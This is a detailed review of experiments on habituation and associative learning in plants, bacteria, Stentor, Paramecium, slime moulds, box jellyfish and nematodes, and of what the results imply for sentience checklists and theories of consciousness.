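Associative learning requires an organism to link two events, or an action and its result. In classical conditioning, a neutral event comes to signal one that matters to the organism. Pavlov's dogs already salivated at food, and after training they also salivated at a sound that regularly came before it. The other main kind is operant conditioning, as when a rat learns to press a lever for food.

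Researchers can mistake sensitisation for conditioning. A worm that has received many shocks may flinch at a light only because the shocks have made it jumpy. In *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms*, some worms therefore received light and shock together, while others received the same number of each at separate, random times. The first group has learned that light predicts shock only if it comes to respond to light more than the second.

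The lists treat the four kinds of learning differently:

| Kind of learning | Crump and colleagues' learning criterion | Mallatt and colleagues' marker for feelings | Unlimited associative learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Sensitisation | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |
| Classical conditioning | Counts if the event is harmful | Does not count | Counts only if open-ended |
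| Operant conditioning | Counts if the organism learns to avoid harm | Counts only if advanced | Counts only if open-ended |

### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka call the learning in the last column unlimited because an animal that has it could form more associations than it would ever have time for. UAL has several components:

- The animal learns about new combinations of features, such as a blue square that smells of mint, and does not confuse them with their separate parts.
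- It learns new actions as well as new triggers for its reflexes.
- It can link two events separated by a gap in time.
- It builds on earlier learning, so that a signal it has already learned can give meaning to another signal.
- It can revise the value of a signal that no longer predicts what it used to.

The case for UAL as a marker starts from features that researchers widely expect a conscious animal to have, including binding separate sensations into one percept, selective attention, holding information over time, a system for valuing things, and a distinction between the animal's own body and the world. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that UAL requires all of them. If they are right, finding UAL in a group of animals is enough to conclude that consciousness has evolved there. They find it in most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods such as octopuses.

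They do not claim that UAL is necessary for consciousness. A simpler animal might have experiences without being able to learn in all these ways, and a dreaming person is conscious while learning very little. A plant that lacked UAL could therefore still be conscious in principle. A plant might also achieve UAL through an architecture very different from an animal's, which is the worry Butlin and colleagues raise about AI.

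In a 2021 paper, Ginsburg and Jablonka reject the claim that plants are sentient. They accept that plants sense their surroundings and respond adaptively, but all living things do this, and plants have not shown unlimited associative learning (UAL). Most experiments on plants have looked for much simpler kinds of learning.

### Dropping a sensitive plant

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaflets within seconds of a touch or a jolt. The botanist Wilhelm Pfeffer reported in 1873 that it responds less to repeated touches. In the best-known modern experiment, reported in *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped potted plants 15 centimetres down a rail onto foam, which made all the leaves close.

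The team gave 56 plants, half in dim light and half in bright light, seven rounds of 60 drops in a single day. After each round, they measured how far the leaves had reopened. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and in later rounds they stopped closing altogether. Another 16 plants received only one drop in the morning and one eight hours later, and their response did not change.

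The plants in dim light habituated faster and more fully. This makes sense if closing protects the plant but reduces its energy supply, because a folded *Mimosa* photosynthesises up to 40% less, and that loss matters most to a plant with little light.

Gagliano and colleagues also report that the plants remembered. Six days later, the dim-light plants still kept their leaves open, while the bright-light plants' response had declined by 23%. The team then swapped the lighting for some of the plants and found that they were still habituated after 28 days without being dropped.

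The evidence for memory is weaker than that for habituation. The team measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, by which time a plant with no memory could have habituated again. They concede this about the six-day test, though they noticed that some plants now reopened after only two or three drops. They think the 28-day test rules out this explanation. But the dim-light plants opened their leaves about as far after the 28 days as they had after their first round of drops, so plants that had forgotten everything could have produced the same result. The plants that moved from bright to dim light did open wider than before, but dim light had this effect on new plants too. The control plants received only one drop in the retest, so the experiment does not show how far untrained plants of the same age would have opened their leaves after 60 drops.

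### Were the leaves tired?

A *Mimosa* leaf that stops closing may be exhausted rather than habituated. The leaf folds when cells in its joints lose ions and water, and it cannot fold again until they take them back up. In 2017, Robert Biegler argued that there was insufficient evidence of habituation in *Mimosa*. In *Plants learn and remember* (2017), Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski reply that Biegler largely assumes the plants were exhausted, and that even he acknowledges that exhaustion does not easily explain all the results.

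Their main evidence against fatigue is a test from the original experiment. After the sixth round of drops, the team shook each plant on a laboratory shaker for five seconds. All the leaves closed, which showed that they could still move. Ten minutes later, the plants went through another round of drops, and their leaves were again open by the end.

This rules out complete but not partial exhaustion. At 250 turns a minute, the shaker turned about 20 times in five seconds, which may be a stronger stimulus than one fall. A partly exhausted leaf might close only for a strong stimulus. Researchers could check by training plants with shakes and then testing them with a drop. If the leaves closed, exhaustion would be a poor explanation.

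Other experiments have the same weakness. In *Learning in Plants*, Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016) describe a study in which *Mimosa* leaflets that no longer responded to water drops still folded when touched with a finger. They take this as evidence against fatigue, but a finger may press harder than a water drop, and tired leaflets might still respond to the stronger stimulus.

*Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* reports a better control. Roots in an electric field turned towards the negative electrode, but the response faded after about three hours. After 17 hours, the researchers reversed the field, and the roots immediately turned the other way. Fatigue cannot explain the fading, because the roots still responded to a field of the same strength.

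Some recent work on *Mimosa* does point to fatigue. *Mechanisms and Plasticity in Leaves and Leaflets in a Creeping Legume*, a 2025 preprint, reports that the response to repeated touches on the joint at the base of the leaf stalk fell sharply at the second touch and stayed low, which it attributes to mechanical exhaustion. The response changed more slowly in the drop experiment, where the leaflets kept closing for several drops, so the two experiments may have measured different processes.

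The drops may not be harmless either. *The transcriptional mechanism behind Mimosa pudica leaf folding* (Renna and Loreto, 2025) found that repeated drops reduced the efficiency of the plant's photosynthetic machinery and mainly switched on genes for resisting stress. A single drop mostly switched on genes for making flavonoids, a group of plant compounds. If the drops stress the plant, its failure to respond to them looks less like learning that they do not matter. Repetition can also strengthen the response. According to *Vegetal memory through the lens of transcriptomic changes*, a 2017 study found that *Mimosa* leaves sometimes stayed closed for longer as the touches continued, which suggests sensitisation.

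*Mimosa* probably does habituate to some extent, as many organisms do, but the lists give it no credit for this.

### Peas, fans and light

Researchers have looked for associative learning in plants since the 1960s, mostly without success or without adequate controls. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues made the strongest positive claim in *Learning by Association in Plants* (2016), which adapted Pavlov's method to pea seedlings. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Blue light, which peas grow towards, replaced the food, and a small fan replaced the sound.

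Training lasted three days, with three sessions a day. In each session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the light came on for an hour, starting 60 minutes after the fan. The fan and light were on the same arm of the Y for some seedlings and on opposite arms for others, so in both groups the position of the fan indicated where the light would appear. The researchers changed which arm had the light from session to session, so that the seedlings could not just keep growing towards one side.

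By the fourth day, the seedlings had grown to about a centimetre below the fork. The team left 19 of them undisturbed in the dark and gave 26 the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light in the arm that had not been lit last. All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew into the arm where they had last received light. Of those given the fan, 8 of 13 in the same-arm group and 9 of 13 in the opposite-arm group grew into the other arm, as expected if they had learned where the fan predicted light.

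In a second experiment, the team shifted the daily cycle of 83 other seedlings so that the training fell at different times of their day. Of 18 seedlings that were trained and tested during their daytime, 11 grew toward where the fan indicated light would appear. Seedlings trained partly or wholly during their night did no better than the controls. Gagliano and colleagues suggest that peas use this kind of learning only when light would normally be available.

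Using two groups with opposite rules was a good precaution, because if peas simply grew toward moving air, the opposite-arm group would have grown the wrong way. But the design doesn't rule out that the fan disturbed the seedlings, so that they lost track of the last light and grew into either arm at random. Across both experiments, 28 of the 44 daytime seedlings followed the fan's cue. If each had grown into an arm at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten.

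The reported statistics do not rule this out, because they compare the seedlings with controls that always grew towards the last light, not with random growth. The team also checked that a fan did not affect growth when both arms were lit. This shows that peas neither seek nor avoid a breeze, but a breeze could still disrupt their response to earlier light.

### The failed replication

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more seedlings. An independent observer scored them in random order, without knowing which treatment each had received. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the fan had no effect, so a small value is evidence of an effect.

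| | Gagliano and colleagues (first experiment) | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and light on the same arm | 13 with fan, 10 controls; p = 0.0027 | 61 with fan, 60 controls; p = 0.335 |
| Fan and light on opposite arms | 13 with fan, 9 controls; p = 0.0017 | 42 with fan, 40 controls; p = 0.387 |
| Growth of controls | All towards the last light | Only slightly more often towards the last light |

The replication found no sign of learning, but the test had flaws. Markel had to exclude about 40% of the seedlings because they grew too fast or too slowly. More seriously, the table's bottom row shows that even light, which the fan was meant to stand in for, had little effect on which way these seedlings grew. Markel also ran controls to see whether the fan alone disrupts growth towards light. They showed no significant effect, but there was little such growth to disrupt.

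In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) mainly object that a stimulus cannot support conditioning unless it reliably produces a response. Food always made Pavlov's dogs salivate, for example. They suspect that light leaked between the closely spaced mazes in Markel's 1.5-square-metre cabinet. Their own mazes stood about 20 centimetres apart in a completely dark room.

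In *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Markel replies that the strange result is the perfect score of the original controls. Experiments on growth towards light usually light a plant from one side for 3 to 24 hours, and *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. The peas received only an hour of light at a time, from changing sides, and it came mostly from above, which should bend a plant less than light from the side. Markel accepts that the tighter spacing raised the background light but, after comparing pictures of the two set-ups, concludes that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in brightness.

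The objection by Gagliano and colleagues is fair, so the replication does not show that peas cannot learn. But the objection does not make the original result more convincing, because the 2016 finding depends on control plants always following the last hour of light, and the one published replication did not reproduce that behaviour. Markel also used a different variety of pea, which might respond less strongly to light.

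Calvo's laboratory, MINT Lab, has also tried to replicate the pea experiment. Its *A case study of learning in plants* presents a 2023 paper on these attempts, in which Aditya Ponkshe, Calvo and two colleagues identify 11 practical problems, from germinating and transplanting the seedlings to designing the equipment, and propose solutions. The paper does not review the evidence. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as failed.

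### New claims from 2025

In *Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants*, Farkas, Király and colleagues (2025) looked for learning in gene activity instead of movement. They divided 168 tomato plants into four groups and gave them ultrasound, simulated drought, ultrasound immediately followed by drought, or nothing. Five or ten days later, they exposed some plants to one stimulus alone and measured the activity of four genes. They report that, for three of the four genes, plants with the combined training used one stimulus as a predictor of the other.

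This is closer than the pea experiment to what Crump and colleagues ask for, because drought harms a plant. But two stresses together may simply change a plant's later responses more than one does. To rule that out, the researchers would need a group that initially received both stimuli at separate times. For two of the genes, they also treated drought as the signal and ultrasound as the event it predicted, although drought came second in training. Ultrasound may not be a neutral signal for tomatoes either, since Farkas and colleagues note that stressed tomato plants emit it.

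In an earlier study, *Arabidopsis* plants trained with sound and heat switched on heat-response genes in response to the sound alone. If effects like this hold up, they would show that cells can store a link between two events, perhaps through chemical marks on their DNA, but not that the plant as a whole had learned to do anything.

In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?* (2025), Vishton and Bartosh tested whether plants can count. They kept 18 pots of *Mimosa* in a tent on a repeating cycle of two days with light and one day without, and measured the plants' movement with a camera. After about 15 days, the plants moved more in the hours before dawn on days with light than on days without.

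An internal clock might have adjusted to the three-day cycle, so Vishton and Bartosh shortened each day to 20 hours. They report that the plants adapted immediately, which suggests the plants tracked the number of light periods rather than the hours. However, the difference in movement before dawn was not statistically significant in this phase (p = 0.415). In a third phase, the researchers changed the day length at random after every cycle. The pattern appeared only when days lasted between 12 and 24 hours, a range they had not predicted.

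All the plants went through the same schedule together, and the camera recorded their combined movement, so a few plants or even one could have produced the pattern. The experiment had no comparison group on a different schedule. Vishton and Bartosh call for a replication that tracks each plant individually. Their result is an intriguing hint that a plant can anticipate a sequence, though this would be neither classical nor operant conditioning.

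### What a positive result would show

Even if a large, well-controlled experiment confirmed that peas can learn to associate a fan's breeze with light, this would not strictly meet the seventh criterion on the animal checklist, because that criterion concerns learning about harm and light benefits peas. Researchers would need to pair the breeze with something damaging and show that the plant then protected itself in response to the breeze alone.

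If a plant did this, its grade would depend on how generously a scorer had treated the other criteria. Under strict scoring, the plant would go from meeting none of the eight criteria to meeting one, and its grade would stay at "unknown or unlikely". Under generous scoring, it would go from two to three and be graded as having "substantial evidence" of sentience, the same as a lobster.

Mallatt and colleagues would not change their verdict even if the peas did learn, because they hold that classical conditioning does not require consciousness. There is good reason to think this about the kind of conditioning in the pea experiment, in which the signal and the event overlap in time, since people appear able to learn such links without noticing them. Gagliano and colleagues themselves point out that artificial networks and machines can learn by association. A positive result would therefore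 be a major discovery about learning, but it would raise the probability that plants are conscious only a little.

Carel ten Cate, who studies animal behaviour at Leiden University, argues that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo use the word "cognitive" more loosely in their review than animal researchers do, which implies more complexity than the evidence supports. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, speaks of cognition in plants, but only in a minimal, non-conscious sense. On this account, cognition requires an organism to combine several signals, choose flexibly between responses, and use information after the original stimulus has gone.

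The peas would also remain far from showing UAL. Their signal was a single breeze, and their response was to grow towards one side, as they already do for light. To show UAL, seedlings would have to learn compound signals, such as a breeze combined with a vibration that predicts light when neither does alone. They would also have to learn despite a gap between signal and light, use the breeze to learn the meaning of a further signal, and change their response when the breeze began to predict darkness. Gagliano and colleagues proposed simpler next steps, including varying the timing of the fan and light and testing other neutral signals. Those experiments would be worth doing only once another laboratory could reliably get the peas to grow towards the last light.

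## How do slime moulds, single cells and the simplest animals score?

Experiments on single cells have produced better evidence of learning than the experiments on peas. This barely raises the cells' overall scores, because bacteria and slime moulds, like plants, lack nerve endings and a brain, and fail the same criteria on Crump and colleagues' checklist. Jellyfish and nematodes have neurons, so more of the checklist applies to them.

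Scientists designed most tests of learning for animals large enough to see and handle. Whether the same tests work for microorganisms was an open question at a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, announced in McGivernLab's *Events*.

### Bacteria

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims towards food by a method called chemotaxis. It alternates between runs, in which it swims fairly straight for about a second, and tumbles, which leave it pointing in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of a nutrient is rising, so runs towards food last longer.

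To detect a rise, the cell has to compare the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. Its receptors control an enzyme that makes it tumble. When a nutrient binds to the receptors, the enzyme becomes less active and the cell keeps running. A slower process then attaches small chemical tags to the receptors, which makes the enzyme more active again. In a simplified model, the number of tags changes like this, where k is a constant:

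- rate of change in tags = k × (usual activity − current activity)

The tags stop changing only when the two activities are equal, so the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling however much nutrient surrounds it. Engineers call this integral feedback, and a car's cruise control uses it to hold a steady speed uphill. The tags also record the cell's recent past.

The enzyme acts on the receptors that control it, forming a loop that roughly matches the one recurrent processing theory describes. The loop meets RPT-1 if the indicator is read broadly. But it only resets the cell's sensitivity and does not build a representation of anything, so it is a good example of the minimal implementation problem.

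Whether bacteria learn depends partly on how learning is defined. When one change usually follows another, some bacteria can respond to the first by preparing for the second. Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, explain that some researchers call this learning, while others object that in most experiments the response evolved over many generations instead of developing within one lifetime. In 2026, Georgia Tech's *Bacteria Can Learn and Form Memories Without a Brain* described research in which bacteria adapted to past experience and kept memories across generations. A dividing cell passes its proteins on to its daughters, so a chemical record could outlast the cell that made it. This would be a form of memory, but it would not show that a bacterium had linked one event with another, as Crump and colleagues require.

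### Stentor's series of responses

*Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond organism. It anchors itself by its narrow end and feeds by beating the tiny hairs, or cilia, around its mouth. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described what one species, *Stentor roeseli*, does when something keeps irritating it. The cell bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. Jennings considered this an elementary form of learning because the same stimulus came to produce a different response, and he argued that fatigue could not explain the change.

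Other researchers later failed to reproduce the series, and most experts dismissed it. *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) points out that the failed replication used a different species of *Stentor*. *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena, 2019) reports microscope films of the original species, which confirmed that the responses form a hierarchy.

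Dexter and colleagues also found that the choice between contracting and letting go resembles a fair coin toss. If each toss is independent of the last, half the cells will let go at the first opportunity, and about one in 16 will contract at least four times in a row before leaving. Chance alone would therefore produce a few cells that might seem unusually patient to an observer.

This behaviour is the best evidence of flexible self-protection in any organism without neurons, because the cell does something new when its earlier response has not worked. It still does not meet Crump and colleagues' sixth criterion, which requires signs that an animal represents where it is injured. A simpler possible explanation is that the effects of the irritation build up inside the cell, and each response starts at a higher threshold than the one before.

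### Does Stentor learn by association?

A related species, *Stentor coeruleus*, contracts when someone taps its dish. After enough harmless taps it stops responding, which is useful because a contracted cell cannot feed. If its response recovers and the taps resume, it habituates faster than it did the first time.

*No Brain Required* (2026), from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the single-celled *Stentor* learns using molecular machinery like that of human neurons. The resemblance is incomplete, however. Drugs that block the making of proteins usually impair lasting memories in animals, but the abstract of the team's paper, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), reports that they sped up habituation in *Stentor*. Shared molecules are also weak evidence of shared experience, since neurons inherited much of their chemistry from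 single-celled ancestors that used it for other purposes.

A Harvard preprint, covered by the science site Refractor in 2026, makes a more ambitious claim. The researchers paired a weak tap with a strong one and report signs that *Stentor* learned to associate them. Samuel Gershman, who also led the 2021 review, told the site that associative learning may have appeared before animals with brains.

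The main alternative explanation is sensitisation, which researchers can exclude by giving other cells the same taps at unrelated times, as in the flatworm experiment. If the result holds up and the strong tap counts as harmful, *Stentor* would arguably meet Crump and colleagues' seventh criterion, which no plant has convincingly met.

### The dispute over Paramecium

Psychologists were arguing about associative learning in single cells long before the *Stentor* preprint. In the early 1950s, Beatrice Gelber, then a graduate student at Indiana University, tried to train *Paramecium* with food. She coated a wire with bacteria, which the cells eat, and dipped it into their dish for 15 seconds on every third trial. When she then dipped in a clean wire, more of the trained cells clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells that had met only a clean wire showed no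 such change.

Gelber later found that the cells did not approach the wire in the dark, which suggested that they detected it by light. They still clung to it three hours after training if she had spaced out the trials, but not if she had crowded them together. Many animals, including bees and humans, also remember better after spaced training.

Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, argued that training had changed the water rather than the cells. Bacteria left behind by the wire could have drawn *Paramecium* to that part of the dish, and he found many bacteria there after training. Gelber replied that she had routinely stirred the dish between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria than she had.

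Other researchers then repeated her result, but found that it disappeared if they stirred the dish vigorously just before the test. They concluded that leftover food had caused it. Gershman and colleagues suggest that stirring spread bacteria through the dish, so that the wire no longer predicted food, and that the cells adjusted. The cells would have had to do this after one stirring, whereas animals usually need repeated evidence before they stop trusting a signal. Both explanations predict the same result, so the experiment can't be used to choose between them. Moving trained and untrained cells into fresh water before the test would be more informative.

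A 1979 experiment avoids the problem of leftover food. *Paramecium* learned to avoid a vibration paired with an aversive stimulus, but not when the two occurred at random. This comparison rules out sensitisation. Because the training involved harm, the experiment is also closer to the seventh criterion than Gelber's work.

Other findings are less encouraging. *Paramecium* escapes from a narrow tube faster with practice, which some psychologists interpreted as learning that swimming down brings relief. But in a similar task, *Stentor* cells swam downward more often even when the exit was at the top. Several experiments with shock or heat gave inconsistent results, possibly because the training altered the chemistry of the water.

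Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber convincingly demonstrated conditioning in *Paramecium*. The evidence supports only the conclusion that conditioning is plausible and that the critics dismissed it too quickly. Nobody has yet excluded the main alternative explanations in a large modern experiment.

Newer evidence comes from another single-celled organism, *Amoeba proteus*. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues exposed amoebae to an electric field together with a chemical that attracts them. They report that the cells later moved in the field as though the chemical were still there. The effect faded within an hour or so. The result would not meet a criterion about harm, because the attractive chemical is a reward.

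### A slime mould that stops avoiding quinine

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* provides the clearest case of habituation without neurons. Boisseau and colleagues tested about 400 of these giant cells. Each day for five days, a slime mould had to cross a short gel bridge to reach fresh food. For some the gel was plain, and for others it contained quinine or caffeine, bitter substances that *Physarum* avoids.

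On the first day, slime moulds facing a plain bridge took about an hour to start and another hour to cross. Those facing quinine took two and a half hours to start and four to cross, and they crossed with a thin tendril instead of spreading out. By the end of the training, they crossed about twice as fast as on the first day. Slime moulds trained on caffeine also started sooner each day.

On the sixth day, the researchers swapped the substances for some of the slime moulds. Those accustomed to quinine avoided caffeine as strongly as untrained ones did, and those accustomed to caffeine did the same with quinine. This rules out general fatigue, because a tired cell would have responded weakly to both. The swap is a better control than the shaking test on *Mimosa*, where the new stimulus may have been stronger than the old one. After two days of plain bridges, the slime moulds' avoidance of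 quinine returned fully and their avoidance of caffeine returned partly.

Boisseau and colleagues infer from the swap that the change probably happens where the cell senses each chemical, not at a central level. A change confined to the sensors is not evidence that the organism combines information.

### Passing on the habit

When two genetically identical slime moulds meet, they can fuse into one. In *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) used this to test whether habituation could pass between them. They trained more than 2,000 slime moulds to cross salty bridges and as many to cross plain ones, then joined them in groups of two, three or four.

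Groups with even one salt-trained member crossed a salty bridge faster than untrained groups. In 72% of cases the part that reached the food first came from an untrained member. The researchers also separated some pairs before testing them. Untrained slime moulds that had been joined to a trained partner for one hour still avoided salt, but those joined for three hours behaved like trained ones. Veins connecting the partners became visible after about two hours.

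Vogel and Dussutour describe this as the transfer of learned behaviour, but later work makes it seem less like communication between minds. Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, found that slime moulds take up salt while they habituate and retain it through a month of dormancy. Making untrained slime moulds absorb salt for two hours also produced habituation. The "memory" may therefore consist largely of salt inside the cell, which would flow into a partner through the shared veins.

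Vogel and Dussutour argue against simple mixing. If the effect were only diluted, it should grow in proportion to the share of trained members. Instead it grew until trained members made up about 40% of the group, then levelled off at a crossing time roughly half that of untrained groups. But dilution could also produce this pattern if the response to salt inside the cell reaches a maximum at a moderate concentration.

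Slime moulds' habituation to quinine may depend on more than the quinine they absorb. A different team repeated the quinine experiment in *Relation between learning process and morphology of transport tube network* and found habituation after four days. Over the same period, the slime moulds' tubes changed from a branching tree to a mesh. When the team disrupted the new network, the habituated behaviour changed too, which they would not expect if retained quinine fully explained the habituation. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* still describes the mechanism as poorly explored.

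### Slowing down on schedule

*Physarum* can also respond to the timing of events. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, let slime moulds crawl along narrow lanes in warm, humid air, then made the air cooler and drier for ten minutes at a time, three times at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed each time. The researchers then kept the air warm and humid, but many slime moulds slowed again when the next dry spell would have arrived.

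After dry spells an hour apart ended, 30% of the slime moulds slowed on schedule one more time, 20% two more times and 10% three more times, while 40% did not. Intervals from 30 to 90 minutes gave broadly similar results. Hours later, a single dry spell could bring the rhythm back, but only when the original interval had been an hour, so Saigusa and colleagues leave open whether this was recall.

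They also offer an explanation that doesn't require expectation in the ordinary sense. Chemical reactions in the cell rise and fall at many different speeds. Suppose each is like a child on a swing, and the swings start out of step. A push every hour brings the swings with an hourly rhythm into step, and they stay together for a while after the pushing stops. In the model, the combined rhythm of the reactions makes the slime mould slow down at the right times, even though the reactions never influence one another.

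The result therefore does not satisfy PP-1, the indicator for predictive processing, because nothing in the model corrects an error. The rhythm simply fades.

### Trade-offs and thinking in slime moulds

Slime moulds come closest to passing one of the behavioural criteria when food and danger are in the same place. Boisseau and colleagues chose a quinine concentration that delayed the cells for hours but did not stop them, and they report that slime moulds turn back at higher concentrations. *Slime mould* (Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues, 2017) also describes *Physarum* choosing richer food even when it must cross worse conditions to reach it.

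This might be the trade-off in Crump and colleagues' fifth criterion. But as with the grass that grows towards light and warmth, simple addition could give the same result if an attractant speeds up movement and a repellent slows it. Researchers would need to test many levels of both and show that the choices do not fit such a sum.

Vallverdú and colleagues go well beyond the experiments. One of them, Audrey Dussutour, helped run the habituation and fusion experiments. They argue that slime moulds know things through a "protoconsciousness", and say that this does not commit them to the view that everything is conscious. But they define consciousness as a higher level of information processing, which a slime mould could have without feeling anything.

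Anaesthetics are no more informative here than in plants. In *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum*, researchers soaked oat flakes, the slime mould's favourite food, in the anaesthetic propofol, and its preference for them declined. The drug may have interfered with learning or just made the oats less attractive.

Habituation is probably too common to distinguish conscious organisms from non-conscious ones. *Engineering Basal Cognition* describes genetic circuits that are small enough to put in a single cell and should produce both habituation and sensitisation. If a few interacting genes are enough, most non-conscious organisms could have the trait, which would put its likelihood ratio close to 1.

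### The box jellyfish

Animals with neurons but no brain can help show how much centralisation learning requires. The box jellyfish *Tripedalia cystophora*, about a centimetre across, hunts among the roots of Caribbean mangroves. According to *Setting the Pace*, it has four integrative centres, called rhopalia, one in each quarter of its body. Each rhopalium also carries eyes, and a ring nerve and looser nerve nets connect the four.

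Hitting a root can injure the jellyfish, because its skin is one cell thick. According to *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation*, the jellyfish pulses faster when an obstacle comes into view and delays the contraction on the side facing the obstacle, which turns it away.

Until recently, reviewers thought that jellyfish and their relatives could not learn by association. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021) mentions a single positive report, in which a sea anemone learned to contract its tentacles at a light that predicted a shock, and says that later work did not replicate it.

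In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues reported that box jellyfish do learn in this way. They put the animals in a round tank with faint grey stripes, which looked like distant roots. At first the jellyfish often bumped into the wall. Within seven and a half minutes they kept about 50% farther from it on average and hit it half as often. The team then removed individual rhopalia and showed them moving grey bars. The rhopalia did not respond until the team paired the bars with weak electrical pulses that mimicked a collision. After this training, the bars alone made the rhopalia send the signal for a turn.

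The jellyfish therefore have a good claim to meeting the seventh criterion, since they learned to link a sight with a harmful event. But a single rhopalium can learn the link without the rest of the animal. If this result holds up, an animal without a central nervous system can pass the learning criterion. By Crump and colleagues' own standard, the criterion would then be badly chosen and should count for less in every organism. The result also raises the question Nick asked about plants, because an animal whose four rhopalia can each learn independently may not have one subject for whom a collision could be bad.

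### The nematode

Researchers know how the 302 neurons of *Caenorhabditis elegans* connect, as *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* notes, so they can look directly for the structures that theories of consciousness describe. Building a working model of the whole animal is still very difficult.

The worm learns by association in several kinds of experiment. *The dopaminergic system of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes one in which worms found food in the same arm of a T-shaped maze five times. They were then more likely to choose that arm in five trials without food. In another experiment, worms were less attracted to a smell after they were exposed to it without food. Mutants that lack normal dopamine learned less in both tasks, and adding dopamine improved their response to the smell. Worms can also learn about salt, temperature and damage to their mitochondria.

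They habituate too. *Ethanol alters mechanosensory habituation in C. elegans* says scientists consider habituation a foundation of selective attention because it filters out unimportant stimuli. This may link habituation to GWT-2, but a filter that dulls one response at a time doesn't amount to a workspace that many kinds of information compete to enter.

Experiments on danger and reward provide more interesting evidence. In 2016, Dipon Ghosh and colleagues placed worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar, which can dry them out, with the smell of food beyond it. Hungry worms were more willing to cross. The team traced the decision to a neuron further along the pathway, which makes the sensory neurons more sensitive to the barrier by sending a chemical signal back to them. Hunger weakens this signal.

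This resembles both a motivational trade-off and the feedback from later to earlier stages that plants appear to lack. A sceptic can reply that the returning signal adjusts sensitivity, like the tags on a bacterium's receptors, and does not help build a unified perception. The worm's signal also responds to hunger, which makes it a better candidate than the bacterium's tags, but it is still far from the feedback in Lamme's account of how people see.

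The nematode's grade depends on how generously one scores it. It has sensory neurons that respond to harmful stimuli, and it learns by association, so a strict scorer would probably credit it with two of Crump and colleagues' eight criteria, which counts as "some evidence". A more generous scorer might also count the ring of nerves in its head as a brain, accept the pathways leading to it, and treat the sugar experiment as a trade-off. That would bring the total to five, or "strong evidence", the same grade as true crabs. Mallatt and colleagues use a stricter test and reject the nematode altogether.

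Birch takes a position between these. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a "sentience candidate" if its sentience is a realistic possibility and there is enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. He classes nematodes instead as investigation priorities, which do not yet qualify as candidates but need further research. Nematodes fit this category because their learning gives some reason to take the question seriously, their grade is unstable, and more research could realistically change the verdict because their wiring is known. They are also extremely numerous, so a mistake could matter a great deal. The philosopher Kristin Andrews draws a bolder conclusion about nematodes.

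### The results compared

In the table, "missing" means there is no good evidence either way. "Negative" means researchers have looked for the feature and not found it, or the organism lacks the necessary body part. "Arguable" means the evidence fits the indicator on a generous reading. The table omits habituation because it isn't an indicator on any of the lists. It also omits the global workspace, for which evidence is missing in all the single cells and simple animals.

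| Organism | Associative learning | Trade-off between harm and reward | Flexible self-protection | Feedback from later to earlier stages of perception | Nociceptors and a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | Disputed; one failed replication in peas | Missing | Missing | Negative | Negative |
| Bacteria | Missing | Missing | Missing | Negative, beyond a loop that resets the sensors | Negative |
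| *Stentor* | Claimed in a 2026 preprint | Missing | Arguable | Missing | Negative |
| *Paramecium* | Disputed | Missing | Missing | Missing | Negative |
| *Physarum* | Missing; earlier attempts had serious flaws | Arguable | Missing | Missing | Negative |
| Box jellyfish | Yes | Missing | Missing | Missing | Neurons but no brain |
| *C. elegans* | Yes | Arguable | Missing | Arguable | Yes, if its nerve ring counts as a brain |

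## Which theories count plants or single cells as conscious?

Plants and single cells do badly in this comparison, but a root tip or a bacterium might already meet the conditions for consciousness under a few theories. If one of these theories were true, the missing evidence in the table would matter much less.

In 1848 Gustav Fechner, the physicist who founded the experimental study of sensation, published *Nanna*, a book on the mental life of plants. As Parovel (2026) recounts in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, Fechner compared nerves to violin strings. He argued that because a flute makes music without strings, an organism without nerves might have sensations by other means. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks feeling requires nerves just because animals feel with them. But it is not evidence that plants feel anything, because we can hear a flute but have no comparable way to detect a plant's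 sensations.

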